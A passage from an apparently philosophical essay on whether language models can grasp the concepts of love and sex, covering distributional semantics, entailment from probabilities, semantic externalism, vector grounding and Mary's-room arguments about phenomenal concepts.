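| invoice | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 92 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 500 |

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures whether a word w and a context word c occur together more often than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

"Love" and "kiss" make up 32 of the 500 pairs, a share of 0.064. The expected share by chance is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032. The pair is twice as common as that, so its PMI is log₂ 2 = 1. The PMI of "love" and "pay" is −3, so that pair is an eighth as common as expected by chance. "Trust" has a PMI of about 1.2 with "friendship" and −1.1 with "sex".

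Cosine similarity compares two whole rows, u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

When rows contain counts, their cosine similarity is 1 if the counts are in the same proportions and 0 if the rows have no contexts in common. For "love" and "sex" it is 1,886 / (48.7 × 50.6), or 0.77. It is also 0.77 for "love" and "friendship", but only 0.39 for "sex" and "friendship" and 0.10 for "love" and "invoice".

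So love resembles both sex and friendship, which do not much resemble each other. It shares kissing with sex and trust with friendship. Nobody entered a definition of love in the table, yet the result agrees with what people told Regan and colleagues, that romantic love involves both trust and desire. The numbers came out this way because the counts were made up. They only illustrate the method, and real counts would be needed to show that English has this structure.

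Even with real counts, the table would leave out a lot. "Jealous" occurs near "love" 16 times, but the table doesn't show whether jealousy is proof of love or a threat to it. It also doesn't distinguish "she left him because he loved her" from "he left her because she loved him". Language models do better because they use word order and much longer contexts. But similarity is not enough for conceptual role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that theories of conceptual role traditionally also require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from what.

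### Recovering inferences from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "They have been married for ten years" entails "They are married" but does not entail "They love each other". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, entailment can be determined from how often people write one sentence after another.

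The proof relies on the fact that people tend not to say what they have already implied. Its imaginary speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, try to tell the listener something new without wasting words. After saying x, such a speaker chooses y with a probability that depends on how much y adds and how costly it is to say:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(α × information that y adds − cost of y)

Here α is the weight that the speaker gives to being informative. This is the formula for a speaker with one set of beliefs, and a language model sees the average over many speakers. Merrill and colleagues showed that x then entails y exactly when

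p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

The right-hand side is the benchmark for a pointless sentence, because saying y a second time adds nothing. Suppose that for every 1,000 texts consisting only of "They are married", one text begins with that sentence twice. If writers also add "They are married" after "They have been married for ten years" once for every 1,000 times they stop there, the ratios match, so the longer sentence entails the shorter one. Now suppose "They love each other" has the same benchmark of 1 in 1,000, but writers add it after "They have been married for ten years" 50 times for every 1,000 times they stop. The ratios differ, so being married for ten years does not entail being in love.

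The theorem requires a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly, speakers who say only what they believe, and listeners who take everything in the first time. Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences, without a model, would work only for the shortest sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimated that four-word sentences would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the amount used for GPT-3, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never encountered, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of the time would do so accurately enough for rare texts such as pointless repetitions.

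Talk of love breaks the assumptions about speakers more than most talk does. People lie about whether they are in love and whom they have slept with. They also say "I love you" several times a day to people who already know it, because hearing it again is reassuring. This repetition raises the right-hand side of the equation, so the test could miss a sentence that entails "I love you". Talk of sex has the opposite problem, because people may leave a sentence out when it is embarrassing, and the formula does not distinguish this from leaving it out because it is redundant.

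People also repeat themselves more than the theory assumes on other subjects. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2. The test detected entailment well above chance on several large collections of sentence pairs, but the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities where the theory predicted lower ones. In books, news and reviews, the researchers found that between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences already followed from the five before them, hundreds of times the rate they would expect from Grice's ideal speakers. Most of these sentences repeated a point or summed it up.

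This is decent evidence that models learn something about which sentences follow from which, particularly since models that predicted text better generally did better on the reversed test. It is weaker evidence that the theorem explains how they learn it. In a correction to the 2022 result, Merrill and colleagues also mention that the test can mistake a near-contradiction for an entailment. "She has never met him" and "She is in love with him" seldom go together, but both may be true if he is a film star.

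### A proof that some meanings cannot be learned

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagined a learner that can ask, as often as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Text answers some of these questions, as when someone writes "Anna's husband is the man in the blue coat", but the reader can't choose which ones.

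They first proved that this learner can succeed if every expression keeps the same value in every context where it makes sense, a condition they call strong transparency. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression it is studying. Two expressions are equivalent if their searches stop at the same string.

They then constructed a class of languages for which no learner can succeed. Their proof uses short computer programs with a hidden number in them, but a marriage can illustrate the idea. Suppose offences are numbered by seriousness, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a wife will forgive either all of them or only those below some secret limit. The learner can ask whether "she would forgive offence n" is true for as many values of n as it likes, provided it eventually stops. If every answer is yes, her forgiveness may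 be unlimited, or it may run out just above the worst offence the learner asked about. Whichever conclusion the learner draws, it will be wrong about some possible wife.

Her husband has the same problem, even if he has a body and has been married to her for thirty years. The proof is about what anyone can conclude with certainty from finitely many answers, so it applies to learners with bodies too. It also requires that the learner make no mistakes. Merrill and colleagues note that the difficulty largely disappears if the numbers have an upper bound. With only 1,000 possible offences, ten yes-or-no questions would be enough, because each can halve the range of possible limits.

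Their positive result does not carry over to talk of love either, because such talk is not transparent. The meaning of "love" depends on context, since in a tennis score it means zero. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) proved that verbs such as "believe" and "want" also break the condition. A woman may want to meet Yuri Gagarin but not the first person in space, if she doesn't know they are the same person. Stories about love depend heavily on this sort of ignorance. In the comics, Lois Lane longs for Superman but overlooks Clark Kent because she doesn't know he is the same man.

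But strong transparency is only a sufficient condition, so a learner may succeed without it. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on an invented logical language and tested whether its internal representations showed which formulas had the same value. In one version of the test, accuracy was 98.8 per cent when meanings were fixed and 79.9 per cent when they depended on context, so learning became harder but not impossible. They also tested GPT-2 and BERT, which performed at chance on sentences with verbs like "want", but both models are long out of date. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder to learn than code.

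### Swapping the labels

The more serious objection to the view is that nothing in the structure of language shows that the word "love" is about love. If we rename every word in the table of counts, so that "love" becomes "bread", "sex" becomes "butter" and "kiss" becomes "knife", then "bread" and "butter" have the same similarity of 0.77 that "love" and "sex" had. If someone made such swaps consistently throughout a whole library and trained a new model on the result, it would learn the same structure under different names, and would write that people "fall in bread" instead of "fall in love".

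Labels do affect a model already trained on ordinary English. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models generally follow rules more easily when the rules reuse familiar words in familiar ways than when they require extensive remapping. But this difference comes from earlier training, so a new model would not show it.

The mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) summarises Newman's point that it is trivial to say some relation gives a set of things a certain structure. Five tins in a kitchen cupboard can have the same structure as the five words in the table if we simply declare that the beans and the tomatoes are 0.77 "close", the beans and the sardines 0.10,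 and so on. So if any relation is allowed, a model's structure doesn't fit love any better than it fits the tins.

The same paper argues that the objection works only if any relation counts. If the relation has to be a real one, such as causing or preferring, most rival interpretations fail, and more fail as the structure gets richer. Love often begins with a meeting, can go unreturned, makes people jealous and may outlast the death of the person loved. Bread isn't related to meetings, jealousy and death in this way, and it is hard to think of anything besides love that is.

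There is some evidence that rich structures can be matched to each other in only a few ways. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers aligned the word vectors of different languages, and translated between them effectively, without being told which words corresponded. But this matches "love" with "amour" without connecting either word to love itself. The texts in both languages also came from people with bodies. The method is like that of Harnad's cryptologists, who already had a language. A sceptic can add that "cause" and "prefer" are also words in the text, so someone could swap their labels too, and something outside the text has to determine which relations they stand for. Structure alone does not seem to be enough, though this leaves open how much has to be added.

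Pavlick thinks a language model may need very little from outside language to connect its words to the world. A hiker who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west. Pavlick and a colleague gave language models a few examples that linked direction words to positions on a grid, or colour words to colour codes. The largest models extended these links to other words significantly better than chance, though far from perfectly. After seeing the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, a model could pick the right word for a distant colour such as navy. In another experiment, researchers used a simple linear map to feed encoded pictures into a language model trained only on text. The captions were roughly right even when the picture encoder had learned nothing from language, though one called a tennis racket a baseball bat.

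If a few anchors are enough for love, photographs could supply some of them, such as those for "kiss", "tears" and "wedding". The analogy with colour is imperfect, because a researcher can type in a colour's numerical code, and nobody has such a code for tenderness. The relations between words might still be enough to convey most of their meaning. A reader who had never felt longing or grief could tell them apart because some of what people write about one isn't true of the other. Longing, for example, usually ends when the missing person returns.

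Philosophers disagree about how much belongs to a concept's role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory that explains meaning by inference needs some interaction with the world, to link what people perceive to what they say, and what they say to what they do. For example, a woman sees her brother's face when a certain colleague rings and concludes that he is in love. He concludes the same thing and cancels his flight home. A model trained only on text can learn what people write about both steps, but it has never seen a face and drawn that conclusion, or acted on it. Philosophers who count perception and action as part of a concept's role would say this leaves the model's concept of love incomplete, while those who count only the relations among thoughts would not.

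## The view that meaning is borrowed from a community of speakers

Structure alone doesn't seem to explain why "love" is about love and not about bread. Semantic externalists have a simpler explanation, which is that the people who wrote the books were using the word for love. They hold that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's community and surroundings, and not only on what is in her head. A learner takes the word over from people who already use it, and its reference comes with it. (Even in the library with its labels swapped, each "bread" is there because somebody once wrote "love", so an externalist could say that it still refers to love, as a word in a code does.)

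### Elms, beeches and arthritis

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for externalism in 1975 with the example of elms and beeches. Many people know that both are trees but cannot tell them apart. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false. So her word "beech" refers only to beeches, even though nothing she knows distinguishes them from elms. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells the example and gives two parts of the explanation: her community has long used "beech" for beeches, and she defers to experts, meaning by "beech" whatever tree they take it to refer to.

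In 1979 Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, extended the argument from words to thoughts. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor answers that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and the same history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. There he would have said something true, and his belief would have been about a different ailment. So both what the man says and what he thinks depend on how other people use the word.

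The same reasoning applies to someone with no experience of sex. Suppose a novice in a convent has read two pages about sex in a biology textbook and believes it always leads to pregnancy. When a nurse tells her that it often doesn't, she will say she was wrong about sex, not that she meant something else by the word.

### Whether a machine can borrow too

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models using the example of Luke, a student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." It was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence, they see no reason why a model trained on the same sentence would need beliefs about Peano, or experience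 of him, for its word to refer to him. The model's input consists of strings that people used to talk about things, and that history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to it.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. They say they have no decisive argument that the words do refer. In their view, whether a word refers depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of that word traces back to the thing it names.

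They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept him as a member of their speech community and take his "Peano" to refer to Peano. They would presumably also take him to mean love if he wrote that he hoped to fall in love. But Izzy has a human brain, wants things and gets answers to his messages, so the example doesn't show that text alone would let a machine without these advantages refer to things.

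The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots could share human concepts but that plain language models such as GPT-3 could not. He reasoned that what a system represents depends on its function. GPT-3's function was to continue texts in likely ways, so it needed information about the word "skin" but not about skin. A medical chatbot has to find out whether the user has a rash and advise her correctly, so it needs information about her skin, even if all of it arrives as text. By the same argument, a chatbot built to advise people on their marriages would need to represent whether a user still loves her husband, because good advice would depend on it.

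Butlin thought that a chatbot with no experience of rashes or marriage could still borrow those concepts in the ways that people do. One way is to defer to other speakers. If the chatbot calls a mark from a felt pen a "tattoo" and the user corrects it, it should change how it uses the word. Another is to use people's reports as an instrument. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can still keep track of curlews by listening to a friend who can, and a chatbot can keep track of headaches by reading what users write about theirs. Love is harder to track this way, since people are more often wrong about whether they are in love than about whether they have a headache.

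Butlin's distinction has become harder to apply, because a language model that has gone through post-training has both of the functions that he separated.

### The vector grounding problem

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make post-training central to their argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to networks that compute with vectors. They separate five things that researchers call grounding, which the word "kiss" can illustrate:

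| Kind of grounding | What it connects "kiss" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | actual kisses |
| Sensorimotor | the learner's stored sights and sensations of kissing |
| Relational | other words, such as "lips" and "greeting" |
| Communicative | what two people in a conversation have settled that they mean by it |
| Epistemic | facts about kissing in a database |

Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another and leave open how any of them is about the world. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network could convincingly continue a recording of a first kiss, including the pressure of the lips. But it would be continuing recordings, as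 a language model continues text, and would have no more direct access to kisses than a language model does. A defender of Harnad could reply that a person's sensations are better than recordings because real kisses cause them. That reply depends on the causal link, which can also run through other people's writing.

On this account, a state inside a system must meet two conditions to be about something. First, it must carry information about that thing, even if only through a long chain of intermediaries. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium meet this condition through testimony, and a model's states could too. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information. This second condition explains how a representation can be wrong, since it gives the state a function that it can fail to perform. Smoke carries information about fire but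 has no such function, so it can't misrepresent fire.

Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can meet the second condition when raters reward true answers. Suppose a user asks whether the contraceptive pill protects against infections, and raters prefer the answer that it doesn't. Training strengthens whatever in the model helped to produce that answer. If an internal state helped by carrying information about infections, carrying that information is now part of the state's function. In a 2026 blog post on the paper, they call this their most straightforward argument. They are more tentative about prediction alone, which they find most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games, and love is not such a domain.

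*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) raises the difficulty that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs. Raters reward what they think is true, so if they all believed that the pill prevented infections, training would reward that answer. For contraception, developers can limit the problem by checking the raters against clinical trials. But raters judging whether a user's husband loves her have only her message and their own ideas about love to go on. So the argument from post-training works better for the medical side of sex than for love.

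Even a state that is about something in the world may not match a human concept. Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly "alien", because its training history is so unlike a human life. For example, a state that researchers label "love" might track something broader than the concept of love, such as any situation in which people expect warm words.

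### The ant and the missing intention

Putnam also gave sceptics one of their best examples, an ant crawling over sand that happens to trace a line resembling a caricature of Winston Churchill. The line doesn't refer to Churchill, however good the likeness, and a sceptic can say that a model's love letter likewise only resembles a love letter. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a version in which ants spell out a sentence about Peano, and reply that the ants don't belong to a community that uses his name. The marks also differ in their causes, since the ant could have traced the same line if Churchill had never lived, whereas a model writes about love as it does because people have loved and written about it.

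That dependence isn't enough for reference, since a footprint depends on a foot without referring to one. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't in general ground its reference. He draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing is the case and not another. Putnam's Twin Earth is a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ. "Water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even among speakers who know no chemistry and have the same beliefs about the liquid. The difference in history may explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not XYZ, but it leaves open why the word refers to anything at all. Language models might lack whatever explains that in people.

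Intention is an obvious candidate. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that people can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature, so externalism about elms and Peano doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary. Many expressions have several possible meanings, and the paper argues that speakers' intentions select among them. "After the scan they talked about sex" could be about whether the baby is a girl or about whether the couple can still sleep together. If a model wrote the sentence without any intention, on this argument nothing would make it mean either.

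Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a demanding intention, to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, from a modest, implicit one, to use a word as one's community does. The demanding intention can't fix reference, because if it did, Luke would have referred to Gödel. Small children seem to have the modest one, although they couldn't explain what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it too. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) also apply externalism to machines, but they think the standard theories are too tailored to human beings and need revising first.

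The externalist case seems weakest here, because deferring to other speakers takes more than sounding like them. A model trained only to predict text learns common mistakes along with correct usage. If most writers thought arthritis could affect the thigh, the model would learn to write that too, and nothing in its training would mark it as an error. Burge's patient, by contrast, accepts that his doctor knows better. Post-training can teach an assistant to accept corrections, which is closer to deference, but an assistant that accepted every correction, right or wrong, would not be deferring to anyone who knew better.

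### How much a borrowed word gives its user

If a model's word "love" does refer to love, the model passes only the least demanding test of having a concept, and Luke shows how little that test requires. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what successful referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Mollo and Millière accept that such grounding isn't sufficient for understanding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the related complaint that inheritance may connect a model's words to earlier human uses but leaves something about them underdescribed.

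Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who give more weight to what is in the individual speaker's mind. An internalist can fairly object that "Peano" is an unusually easy case, because it is a proper name with one bearer and using it competently takes little more than referring to him. "Love" has no bearer that someone once named. A person who could use "love" to refer to love but could not tell it from pity, and did not know that it might make someone jealous, would be missing most of the concept.

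Luke and the novice are poor models for a machine, however, because they know almost nothing about what their words refer to. A language model has read a great deal about pity and jealousy but lacks experience of them. Butlin noticed the same about his medical chatbot, which would know the causes and treatments of headaches better than most people who have them. Externalism is therefore more useful when combined with the view that concepts are roles. The relations among words can supply most of what a competent speaker knows, and the community can settle what the words are about.

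### What counts as having had sex

"Sex" is a harder test for externalism than "elm", because competent speakers disagree about what "sex" covers, while specialists agree about which trees are elms. *Would you say you "had sex" if...?* (Sanders and Reinisch, 1999) reports a 1991 survey of 599 students at a state university in the American Midwest. Of these students, 99 per cent said that penile-vaginal intercourse counted as having "had sex", 81 per cent said that penile-anal intercourse did, and 40 per cent said that oral sex did.

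The sample was random and represented the university's undergraduates, so volunteers with unusual opinions are unlikely to explain the split. But it covered only one university 35 years ago, and usage may have changed since. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. *Check your approach in taking sexual history* describes a later telephone survey in which 486 Indiana residents, aged 18 to 96, answered the same question about 14 specific behaviours. Their answers showed no uniform consensus.

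A learner who followed the majority would say that oral sex isn't sex, and would disagree with two students in five. Experts are not much help. A doctor could correct Burge's patient for misusing "arthritis", but she can't correct a patient for misusing "had sex". If she wants to know his risk of infection, she does better to ask what he did than whether he "had sex", and the article on the Indiana survey advises clinicians to be more specific in this way. A court may define the term for a statute, but nobody has to use that definition in conversation.

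The students may still have shared a concept of sex. They agreed almost completely about the central case, and two of them could argue about whether oral sex counts only if they were talking about the same thing. An externalist can say that "sex" refers clearly to the central cases but has a vague boundary. If so, there is no hidden fact about the borderline cases for a learner to defer to other speakers about, as someone who can't tell elms from beeches can. She can learn only that people disagree and who tends to say what.

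A language model is well placed to learn how people use the word "sex", but its position differs from a student's. A student usually picks up one group's usage and keeps to it. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, because their training texts come from so many, and that this could make the reference of their words quite indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. A model might count oral sex as sex when a nurse asks and not when a teenager does. That would be competent use of a disputed word if the model had worked out what each of them meant. But if it was only producing the most likely continuation of each conversation, it might contradict itself if both asked at once.

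### Whether love has experts

Psychologists and neuroscientists study love, but they don't have the authority over the word that botanists have over "elm". Suppose neuroscientists found a pattern of brain activity in nearly everyone who says they are in love, but not in a woman who had cared devotedly for her husband for thirty years. Most people would conclude that the pattern was not love, rather than that she had never loved him. With water, by contrast, people accepted that a clear liquid which wasn't H₂O wasn't water.

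The lover is another candidate because she knows how she feels, though people do accept correction about their own love. A twenty-year-old woman may insist she loves a man she has met twice, then agree with her older sister a year later that it was infatuation. The sister knew less about the feeling but more about how love differs from similar feelings, which she may have learned from her own mistakes, from watching her friends or from novels.

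Ordinary speakers as a group seem to be the nearest thing to an authority on what love means. Fehr measured their shared views of love, as did Oravecz and colleagues. If these speakers are the authority, someone who wants to borrow the concept should borrow it from as many of them as possible, and a huge collection of their writing is a good place to do that.

A concept can be borrowed only if somebody has it without having borrowed it. People who can't recognise beeches can refer to them because other people can recognise them, or once could. A community in which nobody had ever loved would have no word for love to lend. Externalists can accept this and still hold that a borrower need not have loved anyone. Their opponents can reply that people who have loved have something they can't pass on with the word.

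## The view that only those who have felt love or desire fully grasp them

People who have loved may be unable to convey how love feels when they teach others the word. A girl of twelve who has read a hundred romances can say what lovers do, what they fear and how love affairs tend to end. At nineteen she falls in love and thinks, "So this is what they meant." Some philosophers would say she has gained a concept that nobody can get from books. If they are right, a machine that has never felt anything cannot have that concept, however much it reads.

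### Mary, from colour to sex

The best-known argument of this kind is about colour. In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Using a black-and-white television, she learns all the physical facts about colour vision, including which wavelengths ripe tomatoes reflect and how the eye and brain respond to them. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson wrote that it seems "just obvious that she will learn something about the world" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Knowledge Argument*).

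Jackson argued that if Mary already knew every physical fact and still learned something, then physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts, must be false. He later changed his mind, and *Postscript on Qualia* holds that someone could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough facts about the physical world. But many physicalists who reject his original conclusion still think that Mary learns something, and this is the claim that matters for love and sex.

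*In Defense of Type-A Materialism* (De Sá Pereira, 2016) retells the story of Mary with sex as its subject. In this version, Mary is a neuroscientist who knows everything about the physiology of the female orgasm but has never had one. She works out that her testosterone is too low, treats herself and invites a colleague on a date. When she has her first orgasm, her reaction is "oh, that is what it is like to feel an orgasm!"

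A language model learns less from science than either Mary does, and more from what people say about their own and each other's lives. Its closest human counterpart would be a woman who has read every love letter, diary and sex manual ever published but has never desired anyone. She knows that desire makes people reread messages and lie about where they have been. If she then desires someone for the first time, the question is whether she learns something about desire or only something about herself.

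### Phenomenal concepts

Many philosophers explain Mary's surprise by saying that she acquires a phenomenal concept, a concept of an experience that only someone who has undergone it can have. The most exact statement of the requirement comes from an opponent. According to Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, a concept C is phenomenal only if:

1. experiences of some type, e, belong to that type because of how they are related to a property, p;
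2. p is what C refers to;
3. human beings normally cannot have C until they have undergone an experience of type e.

For sexual arousal, e is the experience of being aroused and p is its felt quality. The word "normally" allows for exceptions that some defenders accept, such as a brain operation that gives someone the concept without the experience. The third condition covers only human beings, so to exclude machines a defender has to add that they have no other way of getting the concept.

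Some theories of phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use to think about how experiences feel, make it plausible that only those who have felt love or desire fully grasp them. Brian Loar held that these concepts are recognitional, meaning that we apply them by recognising a feeling as "one of those", without relying on any theory. David Papineau and others compare them to quotation. Just as a quotation contains the words it is about, a phenomenal concept contains the experience it is about, or something like a sample of it. A machine without feelings would have nothing to recognise on Loar's theory, and no experience for the concept to contain on Papineau's.

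Applied to love, the argument runs:

1. There is something it is like to be in love.
2. Fully grasping love includes having a phenomenal concept of that feeling.
3. A thinker can have that concept only if she has had the feeling.
4. A machine that has learned only by observation has never had the feeling.
5. Therefore such a machine does not fully grasp love.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1. Premise 4 is an assumption, since whether current models have inner states that act like emotions is a separate question. People mainly dispute whether a concept can require an experience and how much of love is a feeling. The word "fully" also limits the conclusion, because someone could accept every step and still think the machine grasps most of what love and desire are.

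### Love for a child not yet born

The philosopher L. A. Paul applied Mary's predicament to major life decisions in a 2014 book and in a paper about parenthood, *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have known without it, and personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be them, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

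A woman might decide whether to have a baby by imagining what it would be like. Paul argues that she can't know how it will feel to see and touch her newborn, because nothing she has experienced is similar enough to predict it from. She therefore can't know which emotions, beliefs and desires the feeling will produce, or how intense they will be. Paul concludes that choosing by imagining the experience is not rational, whatever she decides.

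The argument bears directly on love, because much of what this woman cannot foresee is how she will love the child. But part of her difficulty is predicting her own response. Thousands of parents have written about what they came to care about and what they stopped caring about, and she could read them all without learning which of them she will resemble. Someone who just wants to understand parental love needs to know only the range of what parents feel and do, which books cover rather well.

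*Expecting the Unexpected* replies to Paul that a new experience usually resembles some earlier ones, and that these resemblances give partial knowledge of what it will be like. The woman may have adored a younger brother, sat up with a sick friend and gone without sleep for a week. Similarly, someone who has never been in love can form a rough idea of it from longing, nervousness and delight. This reply helps people more than machines, because a machine that has felt nothing has no such experiences to draw on. Never having been in love is therefore a much smaller handicap than never having had any feelings, and people who have never been in love are poor evidence about a machine that has never felt anything.

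### Lewis and the taste of Vegemite

The American philosopher David Lewis agreed that experience gives people something that lessons cannot, but denied that it gives them information. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he says that knowing what it is like to taste Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, consists of the abilities to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. For example, someone who knows the taste can easily tell whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (1988) adds the ability to remember the experience.

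To show how a thinker could know all the facts and still lack these abilities, Lewis described a device with two parts. One part is a data bank, which stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other part recognises patterns by making a template of each pattern it encounters and comparing later patterns with the template. The device cannot make a template from a description. If the data bank already holds a complete description of a pattern, encountering that pattern for the first time lets the device make a template and recognise the pattern from then on, but adds no information to the data bank. Lewis suggested that people "might be rather like that".

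On this view, a well-read woman who has never desired anyone could know every fact about desire. She would lack only the ability to recognise it in herself, imagine feeling it, and predict from that imagined feeling what she would do. Recognising desire in other people is a different skill, which many people who have felt desire lack.

Lacking the ability to imagine may be more serious. A man who wants to know how his sister would feel if her husband flirted at their father's funeral can imagine being in her place. A machine without feelings has to get the answer another way, such as from what people have written about funerals and about flirting. It may get the same answer, but Lewis's account doesn't guarantee that it will.

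*Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) deals with the objection that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowing that something is so, in which case Mary's new abilities would bring new knowledge of facts. It suggests that Lewis could have answered this objection. In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz complains that nearly everyone who writes about Lewis takes him to deny that any knowledge of facts is involved. Lewis explains in the 1983 postscript that he means the experience does not eliminate any possibilities that were open before.

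That is easier to accept for Mary, who has no physical facts left to learn, than for an ordinary reader. The nineteen-year-old may have expected love to make her anxious and find that it makes her calm, which rules something out. But another person could have told her this, so it doesn't show that people can learn such things only through experience.

### Wondering what it is like

Ball, and Tye in *Consciousness Revisited* (2009), deny that there are phenomenal concepts, meaning concepts that a person can have only after having the relevant experience. Tye had earlier defended them. Both rely on the kind of reasoning that Burge used about a man who thought he had arthritis in his thigh. Ball distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the collection of beliefs that a person associates with the concept. The man had a mistaken conception of arthritis, but he must have had the same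 concept as his doctor, because otherwise they could not have disagreed about it.

While still in her room, Mary can believe that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red and that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. She can also wonder what seeing red is like. After her release, she can truthfully say that she used to wonder what it was like and now knows. Ball argues that this makes sense only if she thinks about red with the same concept before and after her release. The nineteen-year-old can likewise say, about being in love, "I used to wonder what it was like, and now I know."

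Ball also points out that if Mary had acquired a new concept, every belief she formed with it would be new to her. She would discover, for example, that what it is like to see red is not a number, yet this would not surprise her. Similarly, a teenager doesn't learn from his first orgasm that orgasms are not numbers. Defenders could say that experienced people have both the old concept and the new one, but people don't notice themselves having two sets of thoughts about red.

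De Sá Pereira gives a good answer using his own version of Mary. Suppose that after taking testosterone she has a spontaneous orgasm while alone. She may wonder whether *this* is an orgasm or a side effect of the hormone. Her question makes sense only if she is thinking of the same thing in two ways that she hasn't yet connected. People who ask "Is this love?" are in much the same position, often after years of reading and hearing about it. So their thinking does seem to include something new, though it may not be much. De Sá Pereira believes that the new concept tells Mary nothing about orgasms that she didn't already know.

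Ball credits the philosopher David Chalmers, among others, with suggesting a compromise in which Mary, in her room, has the concept of red only partially, by deferring to other people, and needs the experience to have it fully. Ball replies that having a concept only partially doesn't normally prevent anyone from learning a fact by being told it. Burge's patient, for example, can learn from his doctor that arthritis affects only the joints. If Mary's partial grasp of red kept her from learning some fact even when a reliable person told her, her case would be unlike any ordinary case of deference.

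The philosopher Torin Alter has defended the argument from Mary. In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, he grants for the sake of argument that people can borrow concepts of experience from their community, but holds that the argument from Mary needs only minor changes to survive. He has also appealed to the difference between having a concept and having mastered it. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, says this distinction cannot rescue the argument.

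The outcome of this dispute matters a lot for physicalism but rather little for the question of whether a machine can grasp love. Ball's "concept" is close to what a speaker gets by borrowing a word, while most of what a tester would want to know about a machine's grasp of love belongs to what he calls its conception. He accepts that Mary's conception of red is impoverished, because she has no images or memories of it. Tye also allows that full understanding may require the experience. Alter explains in *Tye's new take on the puzzles of consciousness* that, on Tye's view, the "experts" to whom Mary defers are simply people who have seen colours.

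In Tye's own account, Mary gains acquaintance, the knowledge that comes from encountering a thing. He says he is acquainted with the colour red, the city of Athens and the feeling of jealousy. The Athens example somewhat supports the idea that a machine could learn about love and sex by observation, since a person who has never been there can know the city's streets and history better than some visitors do.

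### Pure thinkers

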